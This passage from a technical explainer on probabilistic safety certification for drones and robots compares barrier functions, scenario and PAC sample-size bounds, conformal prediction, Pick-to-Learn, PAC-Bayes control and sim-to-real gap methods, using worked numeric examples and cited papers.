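|---|---|
| x², calculated by hand as above | 0.8375 |
| Polynomial barrier of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
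| Polynomial barrier of degree 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural network as barrier | 0.802 |
| Grid with cells 0.1 m wide | 0.751 |
| Grid with cells 0.02 m wide | 0.975 |

Their software's best barrier of degree 2 guaranteed only 0.001, although x² also has degree 2, so some of the differences between barriers probably come from the software. But even the best barrier's guarantee is far from the true value. For every step, the calculation uses the largest average increase in the barrier from any state in the safe set. A grid has a separate figure for each cell, and Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that its guarantee approaches the best achievable probability as the cells shrink. Barriers of this kind have no such property in general.

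### A condition on the average or on every gust

The function x² is a *stochastic barrier function*, which limits the average change. It must be at least 0 in the safe set and at least 1 outside it, and from every safe state its average after one step must be at most h(x) + c. The argument above then gives

Pr(safe for K steps from x) ≥ 1 − h(x) − Kc

A *robust barrier function* sets a condition for every possible disturbance. Its sign is the other way round, with h(x) at most 0 outside the safe set. From every safe state x, and for every disturbance, the next state must satisfy

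h(next state) ≥ γ h(x), with γ between 0 and 1

If h is positive now, it is still positive after the next step, so the robot never leaves the set of states where h is positive.

For example, suppose a controller halves the drone's offset at every step, and no gust shifts the drone by more than 0.4 m. The function 1 − x² then meets the robust condition with γ = 0.5, so the drone never hits a wall. Without the controller, no robust barrier exists, because a run of gusts from one side would eventually carry the drone out of any bounded range, but the stochastic barrier still guaranteed a safety probability of at least 0.8375 over 10 steps.

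### Three ways to count the samples

In March 2026, Wu and colleagues showed how to fit both kinds of barrier to noise samples when the equations of motion are known but the noise distribution is unknown. They choose a family of functions with m parameters, such as the coefficients of a polynomial. For the robust form, they search for a function that meets the condition for every sampled disturbance and is large on average over the safe set. The states where this function is positive form the *certified set*. For the stochastic form, they replace the unknown average with the sample average plus a safety margin τ.

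A barrier function that fits the samples may still fail for a new gust. Wu and colleagues use three theories to limit this risk. The examples in the table use α = 0.001, and the first two also use ε = 0.01 and 10 parameters.

| Theory | Samples required | Example | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension (robust form) | N ≥ (5/ε) [ln(4/α) + v ln(40/ε)] | 45,618 | One step, from a state fixed in advance |
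| Scenario approach (robust form) | N ≥ (2/ε) [ln(1/α) + m] | 3,382 | K steps, from all certified states at once |
| Rademacher complexity (stochastic form) | N ≥ (U²/τ²) [2R + √(2 ln(1/α))]² | 21 million (U = 8, τ = 0.01, R = 1) | One step, from a state fixed in advance |

The *VC dimension* v is the largest number of points that a family of functions can divide into two groups in every possible way. The first formula needs only a finite v, so it also applies to functions that depend on their parameters in complicated ways. If the function is linear in its parameters, as a polynomial is in its coefficients, v is at most m.

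This linearity makes the problem convex, as the scenario approach requires. Each sampled gust adds one constraint, which requires the barrier condition to hold at every safe state. A new gust therefore satisfies the condition wherever the drone is, with probability at least 1 − ε. Because gusts are independent, the drone stays in the certified set for K steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^K.

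*Rademacher complexity* measures how closely a family of functions can match random plus and minus signs attached to the samples. The third formula assumes a function that is linear in its parameters. U limits the size of the parameter vector, and R limits the size of the terms it multiplies. The formula appears to omit a factor, because the barrier can take values up to U × R under these assumptions, but the confidence term covers only values up to U. For a degree-8 polynomial in ordinary powers of two variables on a disc of radius 1, R is at least 3. The printed formula then gives 60 million samples, while the standard inequality would give 188 million.

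The VC and Rademacher guarantees do not extend to several steps because they hold for one state at a time. Suppose 1,000 states each have their own 0.1% of unlucky sample sets, with no overlap. Then every sample set is unlucky for one state, and a drone that moves through many states may reach that state. Wu and colleagues leave the extension to future work.

The formula for the required number of samples must count every variable that the computer fits to them. To check an inequality over a whole safe set, the software writes polynomials as sums of squares, using auxiliary polynomials called multipliers. The optimisation in the March paper fits one such multiplier to all the samples, but its sample-size formula includes only the m parameters of the barrier. Wu and colleagues point out in their November paper that such multipliers add decision variables. For a barrier with 15 coefficients,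 ε = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the formula gives 4,382 samples. A multiplier with another 15 coefficients would raise this to 7,382. Unless the software used a separate multiplier for each sample, the 99.9% confidence in the March experiments needs more data or a further argument to support it.

### Results on ten test systems

The March paper tests both forms on ten systems with polynomial equations, all with α = 0.001. The table shows four of them. For the robust form, it gives the certified share of the safe set. For the stochastic form, it gives the guaranteed one-step probability averaged over the safe set, with the value for a known noise distribution in brackets.

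| System | Robust, all possible disturbances | Robust, sampled disturbances | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | 45% | 65% (ε = 0.01) | 0.835 (0.845) |
| Predator and prey populations | none | 73% (ε = 0.1) | 0.472 (0.492) |
| Jet engine | none | none | 0.518 (0.528) |
| Six-variable weather model | none | 97% (ε = 0.1) | 0.863 (0.873) |

In the first system, replacing a guarantee against all disturbances with one with ε = 0.01 enlarges the certified set by almost half, but the success probability then falls with time, to 0.951 over five steps. In the predator–prey system, an ε of 0.05 gives 0.857 over three steps. The sampled robust form certified a non-empty set in seven of the ten systems, and the version that allows for all disturbances did so in three.

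For the jet engine, whose disturbance is equally likely to take any value between −1.5 and 1.5, the search found no certified set using the robust form, even with ε = 0.99. The robust form treats every sampled disturbance equally, so a single extreme one can rule out a barrier. The stochastic form weights each disturbance by how often it occurs, and still gives a result for the jet engine.

The stochastic averages are low partly because they include states near the edge of the safe set, where the bound is poor. From one state well inside the predator–prey set, the guaranteed probability is 0.957. The margin τ (0.02 for the predator–prey system and 0.01 for the others) accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two stochastic figures in each row, so knowing the noise distribution would have helped very little over one step.

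None of the ten systems is a robot or has a control input left to choose. To use the method on a drone, an engineer would need to design a controller and include it in the equations of motion. The engineer would also need a limit on gust strength, because the proof requires a bounded region that contains every state the drone could reach in one step from the safe set.

### The price of a long mission

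A per-step failure allowance of 1% sounds strict, but 0.99⁶⁴ is only 0.526. For 99% safety over 64 steps, ε must satisfy

(1 − ε)⁶⁴ = 0.99

which gives ε ≈ 0.000157. With 10 parameters and α = 0.001, the scenario formula then requires

N ≥ (2/0.000157) × (6.91 + 10) ≈ 215,000 samples

The table repeats the calculation for other horizons.

| Steps | Samples for 95% safety | Samples for 99% safety |
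|---|---|---|
| 1 | 677 | 3,382 |
| 10 | 6,610 | 33,700 |
| 64 | 42,200 | 215,000 |
| 600 | 396,000 | 2.0 million |

The required number of samples grows almost in proportion to the horizon. Part of the 215,000 comes from the simplified formula that Wu and colleagues use. The exact scenario bound of Campi and Garatti, from an earlier section, reduces it to about 144,000. Flying 688 complete missions without a failure supports 99% safety at the same confidence. Those missions contain about 44,000 gusts, but they test only the starting conditions that the engineer flew.

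Computing time also grows, because each sample adds a constraint. In the first test system, the optimisation took 25 seconds with ε = 0.05 and 453 seconds with ε = 0.01, which needs five times as many samples. If that trend continued, 215,000 samples would take several days. More constraints also shrink the certified set, which fell from 86% of the safe set at ε = 0.5 to 65% at ε = 0.01. For a long mission, ε must be so small that the method comes close to a worst-case analysis.

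The stochastic form would do worse over 64 steps, even if its theorem were extended to cover them. The margin τ enters the bound at every step, so τ = 0.01 would weaken the bound by 64 percentage points. Keeping the total loss to one point would require dividing τ by 64, which would multiply the sample count by 64² = 4,096, from the 21 million in the earlier table to 86 billion.

### Staying safe forever

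The March method cannot certify a robot with no time limit, because (1 − ε)^K falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. The November paper explains when a guarantee with no time limit is possible. Suppose the safe set is bounded and includes its edges, and gusts can take any value in a known, bounded set. Then a robot has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state only if the safe set contains a *robust invariant set*, a set of states that no possible sequence of gusts can force the robot to leave.

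The proof uses the group of states with the highest probability of staying safe forever. The probability at each of these states is the average of the probabilities at the states that may follow it. None of those can be higher than the maximum, so the gusts that lead out of the group must have a total probability of zero. But if any possible gust led out, very similar gusts would too, and together they would have a positive probability. So no possible gust takes the robot out of the group.

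In the example with the controller that halves the offset, gusts of at most 0.4 m can never push the drone into a wall. Suppose instead that gusts can reach 0.6 m, and that each step has a 1% chance of a gust above 0.58 m from the left. Four of these in a row take the drone past the right-hand wall from anywhere between the walls. Fewer than one 64-step mission in a million would end in this way. But over unlimited time, four such gusts in a row are certain to occur, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

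When a robust invariant set exists, Wu and colleagues compute one from the equations of motion and the set of possible disturbances. They then use noise samples to certify that the robot reaches this set from outside without leaving the safe set. For this step they fit a function h that must grow by a factor γ > 1 at every step until the robot arrives. Outside the invariant set, h cannot exceed some maximum H. A robot that starts with h = b must therefore arrive within

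J = ⌊log(H/b) / log γ⌋ + 1 steps

where the brackets mean rounding down. If H = 1, b = 0.2 and γ = 1.5, then J = 4. With ε = 0.03, the robot reaches the invariant set with probability at least 0.97⁴ = 0.885, and after that nothing can make it leave. The bound therefore holds for all time.

The sample-count formula is the same as before, with m + 1 in place of m. The method sets the troublesome multipliers using a separate batch of samples and uses the main batch to fit only one extra number, which scales those multipliers. In the experiments both batches were the same size, so the total number of samples was twice what the formula gives.

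In the paper's first example, the largest robust invariant set fills 10% of the safe set. With ε = 0.03 and 1,528 samples in each batch, the method certified 87% of the safe set, though the bounds were weak near the edge of that region. Averaged over three runs, 43% of the safe set had at least an 80% chance of staying safe forever. From one starting state the bound was 0.941, because the robot needs at most two steps to reach the invariant set. The March method's bound falls below 0.05 after 100 steps.

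The method enlarged the certified region in all nine test systems. In simulations of the predator–prey example, with 1,000 runs from each of 100,000 starting states, the observed safety rates over 1,000 steps exceeded the certified bounds. But in seven of the nine systems, the disturbance has no effect when all the state variables are zero. This makes an invariant set easier to find than it would be for a drone, which a gust pushes wherever it is.

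### Why an engineer must supply the set of possible gusts

Sampling cannot determine which gusts are possible. A gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step has an 86% chance of being absent from 1,528 samples, yet it will occur repeatedly over unlimited time. Even with more samples, rarer gusts can still be missed. The engineer must therefore supply the set of possible gusts from physics or from an operating limit.

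If the supplied set is too small, the robot may leave the supposed invariant set, and the infinite-time guarantee fails. If the supplied set is too large, the guarantee remains valid, but the computer may find no invariant set and so certify nothing. In the first section's worst-case example, no bounded area contains an invariant set because the strongest gust exceeds what the control input can undo.

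Noise without an upper limit can make it impossible to guarantee that a robot will stay safe forever. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that if a robot's safe set is bounded and Gaussian noise is added to its state at every step, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. An engineer who takes the Gaussian Dryden model literally therefore cannot certify that a drone hovering between walls will stay safe forever.

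If a mission ends when the drone reaches its goal, Badings and colleagues can compute a guarantee without a time limit, even with unbounded noise. Suppose that at each step the drone has at least an 8% chance of reaching the goal and at most a 0.2% chance of crashing, and otherwise tries again. It eventually succeeds with probability at least 0.08/(0.08 + 0.002), or about 97.6%. This works because the risk stops adding up once the drone reaches the goal. If it had to hover there forever, the bound would no longer apply.

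### An objection to earlier proofs

Some earlier methods fit barriers to data with a shorter argument. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) covers robots whose equations of motion are also unknown. Its method uses repeated samples to estimate the barrier's average after one step, and limits the error with *Chebyshev's inequality*, which bounds how often a sample average strays far from the true one.

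In their March paper, Wu and colleagues object that this inequality applies only to a function chosen before sampling. Here the computer uses the data to pick the barrier, and it tends to pick one whose sample average happens to be too low. They conclude that the step "requires additional justification" and name two later papers by Salamati and Zamani that also use it. The VC and Rademacher bounds avoid the problem because they hold for every function in the family at once.

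The proof by Salamati and colleagues has a second gap of the same kind: it applies the inequality at one state, but the barrier condition must hold at every sampled state. If the variance is at most 0.01, an error margin of 0.01 and a risk of 1% require 10,000 noise samples for one state. Covering 1,000 states with the union bound would require 10 million samples per state, even for a barrier fixed in advance.

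### When to use a barrier

A barrier suits a robot that already has a controller and must stay inside a region, especially if its motion is nonlinear or it has too many state variables for a grid. The six-variable example in the March paper took less than two minutes on a desktop computer. A polynomial of degree 4 in twelve variables has 1,820 coefficients, while the coarse twelve-variable grid described earlier has 244 million cells. But the number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree. In six variables, it rises from 210 for degree 4 to 3,003 for degree 8, and the scenario formula requires more samples for each added coefficient.

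A grid is usually better for a mission like the drone benchmark, where the engineer still needs a controller and the drone must reach a goal. Searching for a controller and a barrier together is generally a non-convex problem, so the computer may miss good solutions. The March method also covers only safety, but *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) constructs barriers for reach-avoid properties with a time limit, and the November method certifies reaching an invariant set. For a robot with few state variables, a fine grid can also give a much tighter guarantee, as in the example with the two walls.

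## Certifying a finished controller from complete runs

An engineer can certify a finished controller by flying complete missions and counting the failures. This requires no grid, barrier function or equations of motion. Each mission counts as one sample, however many gusts it contains.

### One mission, one sample

The formula for trials without a failure requires 688 missions, all successful, to certify a success probability of at least 99% with 99.9% confidence. This number is the same whether a mission has 10 steps or 600, whereas certification with a barrier function requires more samples for longer missions. With one-second steps, 688 drone missions of 64 steps take about 12 hours of flight time.

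The calculation uses only the list of successes and failures, so the engineer doesn't need to know the drone's mass, and gusts within a mission may be correlated. But the missions must be independent of each other, with conditions drawn from the same distribution as those of later flights. To make a claim about a whole year's weather, an engineer could pick 688 random times in the year and fly at each one. This would take a year, although the total flying time is only half a day.

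A test that allows no failures also rejects many good drones. A drone that fails on 0.2% of missions fails one-fifth as often as the claim allows, yet it has only a 25% chance of completing 688 missions without a failure. A longer test that permits a few failures rejects fewer good drones. If the engineer plans 2,000 missions, up to seven failures still support a success rate of at least 99% at 99.9% confidence, and the same drone has about a 95% chance of passing.

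### What the result does not cover

The certificate applies to one controller and one mix of starting points, surroundings and weather. It bounds the average failure rate over that mix, so the rate on windy days may be much higher, as with pooled wind samples.

After a software change, the old runs are evidence only about the previous controller. Engineers can sometimes still use them by replaying the recorded sensor data through the new software. If it issues the same commands throughout a flight, it would have flown that flight the same way. Any flight on which a command differs must count as a failure, and with one such flight, the 99% claim needs 920 missions instead of 688. The replay is valid only if engineers did not use the logs to design the change. An update that alters how the drone flies needs new runs.

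### Conformal prediction on whole flights

A count of failures answers one question about one set of obstacles. *Conformal prediction* instead turns the flights into a distance, such as how far the drone may stray from its planned path. The engineer can then compare this distance with different obstacle maps, provided that the obstacles don't change how the controller flies. The steps are:

1. Choose a *score* that summarises a whole flight in one number. Here it is the drone's largest distance from the planned path at any step.
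2. Fly N new missions, the *calibration runs*, and calculate the score of each.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. Draw a tube with this radius around the planned path. If the tube contains no obstacle, any flight with a score below the threshold is free of collisions.

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the engineer flies 19 calibration missions. The threshold is the score at position 20 × 0.95 = 19, which is the largest, say 1.4 m. The next flight is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it strays further than 1.4 m is 1 in 20. One threshold covers every step because each score is the worst value in its flight.

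But this 5% is an average over every set of 19 flights that the engineer might have flown. If the engineer's 19 flights happened to be calm, the tube may be too narrow, and every later mission will use the same tube. The chance that the tube contains fewer than 95% of future flights is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%.

The PAC form of conformal prediction limits this risk by choosing a higher score. The engineer finds the largest r for which the binomial tail B(r, N, ε) is at most α, then uses the score with exactly r scores above it. The table compares both forms for ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05.

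| Calibration runs | Average form uses | Risk of covering less than 95% | PAC form uses | Risk of covering less than 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest score | 37.7% | not available | – |
| 59 | third largest | 42.9% | largest score | 4.8% |
| 100 | fifth largest | 43.6% | second largest | 3.7% |

Under the average form, coverage from a single calibration can still fall below the target however much data is collected, although more data makes large shortfalls less likely. An engineer who calibrates once and then flies thousands of missions should ask for the PAC form. It needs at least 59 runs for 95% coverage at 95% confidence, and 688 for 99% coverage at 99.9% confidence, the same numbers needed for a test in which no run fails.

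### Reachable sets from 100 runs

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the PAC form to robots whose equations of motion are unknown. The method computes a *reachable set* for each time step, which is a region that should contain the robot at that step.

The method first fits a linear model to 100 training runs. For each of 100 calibration runs, the model uses the starting state and the control inputs to predict the entire path as if there were no noise. The difference between the real and predicted paths contains the accumulated noise and any error in the model. Each component of this difference is divided by its standard deviation at that step, which makes early and late errors comparable. The run's score is the largest of these ratios. With 100 calibration runs, the threshold is the second largest score.

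The method calculates the reachable sets, which contain every state the model could reach from the permitted starting states with the permitted inputs. It then enlarges each set by the threshold times the standard deviation. A controller passes if none of the enlarged sets touches an obstacle.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated linear system with five state variables and Gaussian noise, over five steps. They repeated the calibration 1,000 times, using 100 runs each time. Fewer than 95% of new runs fell below the threshold in 3.7% of the repetitions, exactly the rate the theory predicts. With the average form, this happened in 44.2% of the repetitions. When they increased the number of steps to 50 and still used 100 calibration runs, the method's rate was 3.5%.

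Scoring whole runs also made the sets smaller. Calibrating the error of a single step and adding it up along the path gave a final set with 11 times the volume. With 100 calibration runs, the PAC form's final set was 27% larger than the average form's, but with 5,000 it was only 3% larger.

The paper also tests what happens when the robot starts elsewhere or uses a different controller. The table compares its score with two simpler ones. One measures how far the robot lies outside the model's own reachable set, and the other scales a box around the states seen in training. Each number in the table is the share of new runs that stayed inside the sets at every step.

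| Conditions of the new runs | Prediction error | Distance from the model's set | Box around past states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 100.0% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| New starting states | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| New controller | 100.0% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Both, chosen to push the robot far out | 100.0% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The prediction error remains reliable under a new controller because the noise doesn't depend on the controller. Changing the controller affects this score only through errors in the fitted model. A box around past states, by contrast, mostly reflects where the robot went under the old controller. The drawback is that the sets based on prediction error had almost six times the volume of the others.

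For a changed controller, the evidence for this robustness is mainly experimental, and all of the experiments were simulations. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee only if the engineer knows a limit on how much the model's error can change the score and adds twice that limit to the threshold. They leave estimating this limit to future work. On a real drone, a new controller might also choose a route behind a building, where the wind is different.

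### Pick-to-Learn

Testing and conformal prediction both require the engineer to set aside runs that are not used in the design. With only 50 recorded flights, this leaves little data for designing the controller or certifying it. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that uses the whole dataset for both.

The procedure needs an initial controller, any algorithm that designs a controller from data, and a way to rank failures. It tests the current controller on every recorded gust sequence outside the training set. If the controller fails on any of them, the procedure adds the one with the worst failure to the training set, designs a new controller and repeats the test. It stops when the controller succeeds on all the sequences it was not trained on.

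If only a few sequences were enough to produce a controller that handles all the others, it will probably handle new ones too. Let T be the final number of training sequences, out of N. In terms of the binomial tail, the certified failure allowance ε is the solution above T/N of

N ε [B(T, N, ε) − B(T − 1, N, ε)] = α [1 − B(T, N, ε)]

where B(−1, N, ε) is zero. The difference in the brackets on the left is the probability of exactly T failures. With N = 49 and α = 0.008, a training set of seven sequences gives a certified success probability of about 64%. If the initial controller already handled all 49, the result would be 87%. The bound doesn't depend on how the design algorithm works, so that algorithm can be a neural network or a rough heuristic.

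Paccagnan and colleagues tried this on the drone benchmark of Badings and colleagues, using 5 to 200 recorded gust sequences of 64 steps each. Inside the loop, they designed the controller with an interval MDP whose probability intervals were deliberately too narrow to support a guarantee on their own. For comparison, they ran the ordinary interval MDP method with Clopper–Pearson intervals. Both methods had an overall confidence of 99.2%.

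With 50 sequences, Pick-to-Learn certified a success probability above 64% on average over 100 repetitions, compared with 38% for the ordinary method. Its controllers also succeeded more often in simulation, especially with few sequences. Narrower intervals make the search for a controller less cautious, and the certificate no longer depends on every interval being right.

Fifty sequences contain 3,200 gusts, the same number Badings and colleagues used to reach their guarantee of 0.75, though their drone started from a different point. The figure of 64% is lower but is the stronger result, because their interval risk was too large to give any overall confidence.

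The gusts within a sequence may be correlated, although in this experiment they were independent. But Pick-to-Learn needs a model of the drone, because it must test each new controller against the same recorded gusts, which an engineer cannot reproduce outdoors. If the model has the wrong mass, the certificate applies to a drone with that mass rather than to the real one.

Paccagnan and colleagues also compared the procedure with conformal prediction, using 2,000 simulated runs of an oscillator. For the same certified risk, the procedure produced a reachable set more than 10% smaller, because it did not have to hold back any data.

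### PAC-Bayes control

A delivery drone's surroundings may vary as much as the wind. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) treats each obstacle course as one sample from an unknown distribution of environments and bounds how often a robot will fail in a new one. An environment can also include wind gusts.

The engineer first assigns a probability to each candidate controller, before seeing any data. This assignment is the *prior*. After simulating the candidates in N environments, a computer chooses new probabilities that favour the controllers with fewer failures. The robot then picks a controller at random according to these probabilities. With confidence 1 − α,

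failure rate ≤ average failure rate in the N environments + √( (D + ln(2√N/α)) / (2N) )

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the prior. This term limits overfitting because the margin grows as the new probabilities move further from the prior. The bound holds for all possible new probabilities at once, so the computer can search for the ones that make the bound smallest.

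Suppose there are 100 candidates with equal prior probabilities, N = 1,000 and α = 0.01. If the computer puts all the probability on one controller, D is ln 100 = 4.6 and the margin is 8.2 percentage points. For a short list like this, an engineer can get a slightly smaller margin, 6.8 points, by dividing α among the 100 candidates and using Hoeffding's inequality. PAC-Bayes is more useful when there are infinitely many candidates, such as all the possible weights of a neural network.

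Majumdar and colleagues calculate their final figures with a tighter version of the formula. For a simulated ground robot, 100 environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 82.2%, and 10,000 environments gave 90.4%. The true rate was between 91% and 92% in both cases.

They then flew a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone, across a netted area of 7 by 18 metres at 2 metres per second. The drone had to avoid large cylinders for five seconds and land safely. It had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked it and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The guarantee, computed from 1,000 simulated environments, was 88.6% success at 99% confidence. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

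The certificate is therefore based on simulated runs, although Majumdar and colleagues had fitted the simulator's equations to measurements of the drone. The hardware result agrees with the certificate, but there were too few trials to confirm it. A drone that succeeds only 72% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of at least 18 successes in 20 trials.

Later work applied PAC-Bayes to drones that steer by camera, again in simulation. *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020) reports guaranteed success in 75–80% of new environments on average. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) adds external disturbances and a drone model with twelve state variables, and guarantees 80.3% success at 99% confidence.

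PAC-Bayes bounds can be loose. In a simple control problem with 128 recorded runs, Paccagnan and colleagues used PAC-Bayes to obtain an average bound of 0.353 on the failure rate, when the actual rate was 0.179. With Pick-to-Learn, the average bound was 0.294 and the actual rate was 0.164.

### Bounding the gap between simulator and hardware

A certificate from simulated runs would carry over to the robot if an engineer could bound the difference between the simulator and the robot. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) measures this difference on real robots, then tests controllers in a simulator that includes it.

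The experiments used small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a shared laboratory at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. The simulator for both was a simple model of a vehicle that drives forward and turns. Each robot was sent to random positions and given random commands, and the error was how far it ended up from the model's prediction after one step. The largest of 600 such errors on the wheeled robots was 0.198. By the scenario approach, a new error will stay below this value with probability at least 99.5%, at 95% confidence. For the four-legged robot, 100 observations supported a probability of at least 97% at the same confidence.

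Akella and colleagues then added random errors, up to the measured size, to every simulation step. They searched for a controller that reached its goal without crashing among randomly placed obstacles, and used 300 simulated runs to certify a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. They had tried at least ten sets of controllers, which weakens the stated confidence, but another 20,000 simulated scenarios supported the result. On hardware, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 test runs and the four-legged robot in all ten.

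The 99% figure is not proven for the hardware, because the bound on the gap covers one step at a time. The proof covers only runs in which every error stays below the limit. Over 200 steps, the per-step probabilities multiply to 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002 for the four-legged robot. The real success rate can be much higher, as the tests suggest, because an unusually large error does not necessarily cause a crash.

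The simulated errors also differ from real ones in direction. The simulator draws a new random error at each step, so many of the errors cancel out. A real robot with a misaligned wheel might drift left at every step, and it could end up far from any simulated path even if each error was below the measured limit.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the size of the gap depend on the robot's state and control input, so the controller can be less cautious where the model is accurate. They also show why the gap needs to include randomness. A controller from an earlier method, which assumed that the simulator always responds the same way, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting state.

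Their method estimates the simulator's average response from repeated runs and bounds the error with Chebyshev's inequality. The proof applies the inequality at only one state and input, the same gap as in the barrier proof of Salamati and colleagues. The work uses a detailed simulator in place of the real robot throughout, so it contains no evidence about hardware.

### Conformal prediction on real quadrotors

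Some safety conditions are easier to recognise than to write down. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches simulated drone flights and stops any that look unsafe. The score of a new state is its distance from the nearest state at which the person stopped a flight. The drone raises an alarm when this score falls below a threshold set by conformal prediction.

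The system is guaranteed to miss at most a chosen share of unsafe flights, on average over the data. With 25 stopped flights, the smallest share it can guarantee is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. The guarantee doesn't limit how often flights become unsafe or how often the alarm is false.

Feldman and colleagues used the alarm to switch a quadrotor into a backup mode that steers towards states from earlier safe flights. They tested it in 30 real flights, five for each of six tasks. With the backup mode, the controller was safer but still occasionally violated a safety threshold, possibly because the hardware behaved differently from the simulator. The guarantee does not strictly cover these flights, because it applies to the errors of the original controller and the backup mode changes which errors occur.

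*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on real data during flight. A 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a fan-driven wind of 7.6 metres per second. A neural network, updated twice a second, learned how the wind affected the drone's motion. Ten times a second, conformal prediction used up to 120 recent measurements to bound the network's error at the 90% level. The controller then chose inputs that were safe for any error within the bound.

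Recent measurements received more weight because the wind changes, a problem that a later section covers. The 90% applies to a single prediction, so it is not the chance of completing a whole flight safely. In ten seconds, the drone uses 100 such bounds. If each had an independent 10% chance of being too small, almost every flight would contain several that were, though this would not necessarily cause a collision.

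### A fixed-wing aircraft among obstacles

In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) also compute guarantees in flight, but from simulated trajectories. Their aircraft has a 32-inch wingspan and a depth camera, and it cannot stop and turn round at a dead end. Every 0.1 seconds, a computer uses a model of the aircraft to sample 1,024 possible trajectories for the next 1.1 seconds. It then uses these to calculate an upper bound on the probability of breaking a safety limit, such as a minimum distance of 0.6 metres from obstacles. The bound holds with 95% confidence, and the controller tries to keep it below 10%.

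A policy trained by reinforcement learning, through trial and error in simulation, guides the search towards the distant goal. The table compares the combined controller with this policy alone and with a version that uses a map and a conventional route planner.

| Controller | Success in 100 simulated environments | Success in 10 real environments |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 81% | 40% |
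| PAC controller with map and route planner | 85% | 40% |
| PAC controller guided by the learned policy | 90% | 80% |

All three did worse on hardware. Polevoy and colleagues suggest that noise in the depth camera and differences between the model and the real aircraft may explain the drop. In one flight, false camera readings made the calculated risk jump. A bound from sampled trajectories cannot correct for such problems, because every sample comes from the same model and the same camera image.

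The combined controller's advantage is promising but uncertain. If the two controllers were equally good, their runs were independent, and they had 12 successes in 20 runs between them, one chosen in advance would still do at least this much better than the other about 8% of the time.

### What the hardware runs support on their own

The hardware tests with a clear count of successes can also serve as run-level tests. For each one, the table gives a 95% confidence lower bound on the success probability, assuming independent runs. These bounds are calculated without using any of the simulations or models.

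| Hardware test | Data behind the published certificate | Successful runs | Bound from these runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot Swing drone (Majumdar and colleagues) | Simulated environments | 18 of 20 | 72% |
| Wheeled robots (Akella and colleagues) | Real one-step errors, then simulated runs | 40 of 40 | 93% |
| Four-legged robot (Akella and colleagues) | Real one-step errors, then simulated runs | 10 of 10 | 74% |
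| Fixed-wing aircraft (Polevoy and colleagues) | Trajectories sampled from a model in flight | 8 of 10 | 49% |

To certify 95% success at 95% confidence from hardware runs alone, an engineer needs 59 runs without a failure, more than any of these tests included. Simulated runs are much faster. Majumdar and colleagues simulated one run of the ground robot in about 0.01 seconds, so 59 runs take less than a second.

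## Allowing for errors in the model of the robot

A certificate that relies on a model does not cover a drone that is heavier than the model assumes. To allow for such errors, an engineer can specify a range for each unknown quantity or use data to learn how the drone moves. Either way, the guarantee depends on a limit that the engineer has to supply.

### A payload of unknown mass

Suppose an engineer knows only that a delivery drone and its parcel together weigh between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Gusts vary from one second to the next, so a probability distribution describes them well. The mass stays the same for the whole flight, and the engineer has no basis for calling 1.2 kg more or less likely than 0.9 kg. Researchers call the randomness of the gusts *aleatoric* uncertainty and the ignorance about the mass *epistemic* uncertainty.

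More noise samples reduce only the uncertainty about the gusts. Suppose the drone flies at 4 m/s, and the controller assumes a mass of 1 kg and applies a braking force of 4 N for one second to stop it. If the mass is right and the gusts add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s to the final velocity, that velocity is within 0.5 m/s of zero with probability 0.988. A drone of 1.25 kg slows by only 3.2 m/s, so the probability falls to 0.067. An engineer who combines 10,000 accurate gust samples with the wrong mass will calculate a 99% interval for this probability of about 0.984 to 0.990. A million samples would narrow the interval, but it would still be near 0.988 instead of 0.067.

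Inventing a distribution for the drone's unknown mass would hide how much the success rate depends on it. If a light drone succeeds on 99% of flights and a heavy one on 71%, treating the two masses as equally likely gives a success rate of 85%, which is wrong for both.

### Turning each sample into a box

In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) sample the wind gusts but take the worst case over a range of possible values for the robot's mass. The certified success probability then holds, with the stated confidence, for every mass in that range.

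They first pick a nominal mass, such as 1 kg, and use it to choose the control inputs. The next state is then the nominal prediction plus the gust plus an error caused by the wrong mass. With one-second steps and no air drag, the error in the velocity is

(1/m − 1) × u

where m is the true mass in kilograms. If u lies between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², the error can reach 0.5 m/s in either direction, when the drone is lightest. Each gust sample therefore gives a range of possible landing velocities instead of a single one. With several state variables, the range becomes a box.

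The table shows five gust samples for a target velocity of zero and a region from −1 to 1 m/s.

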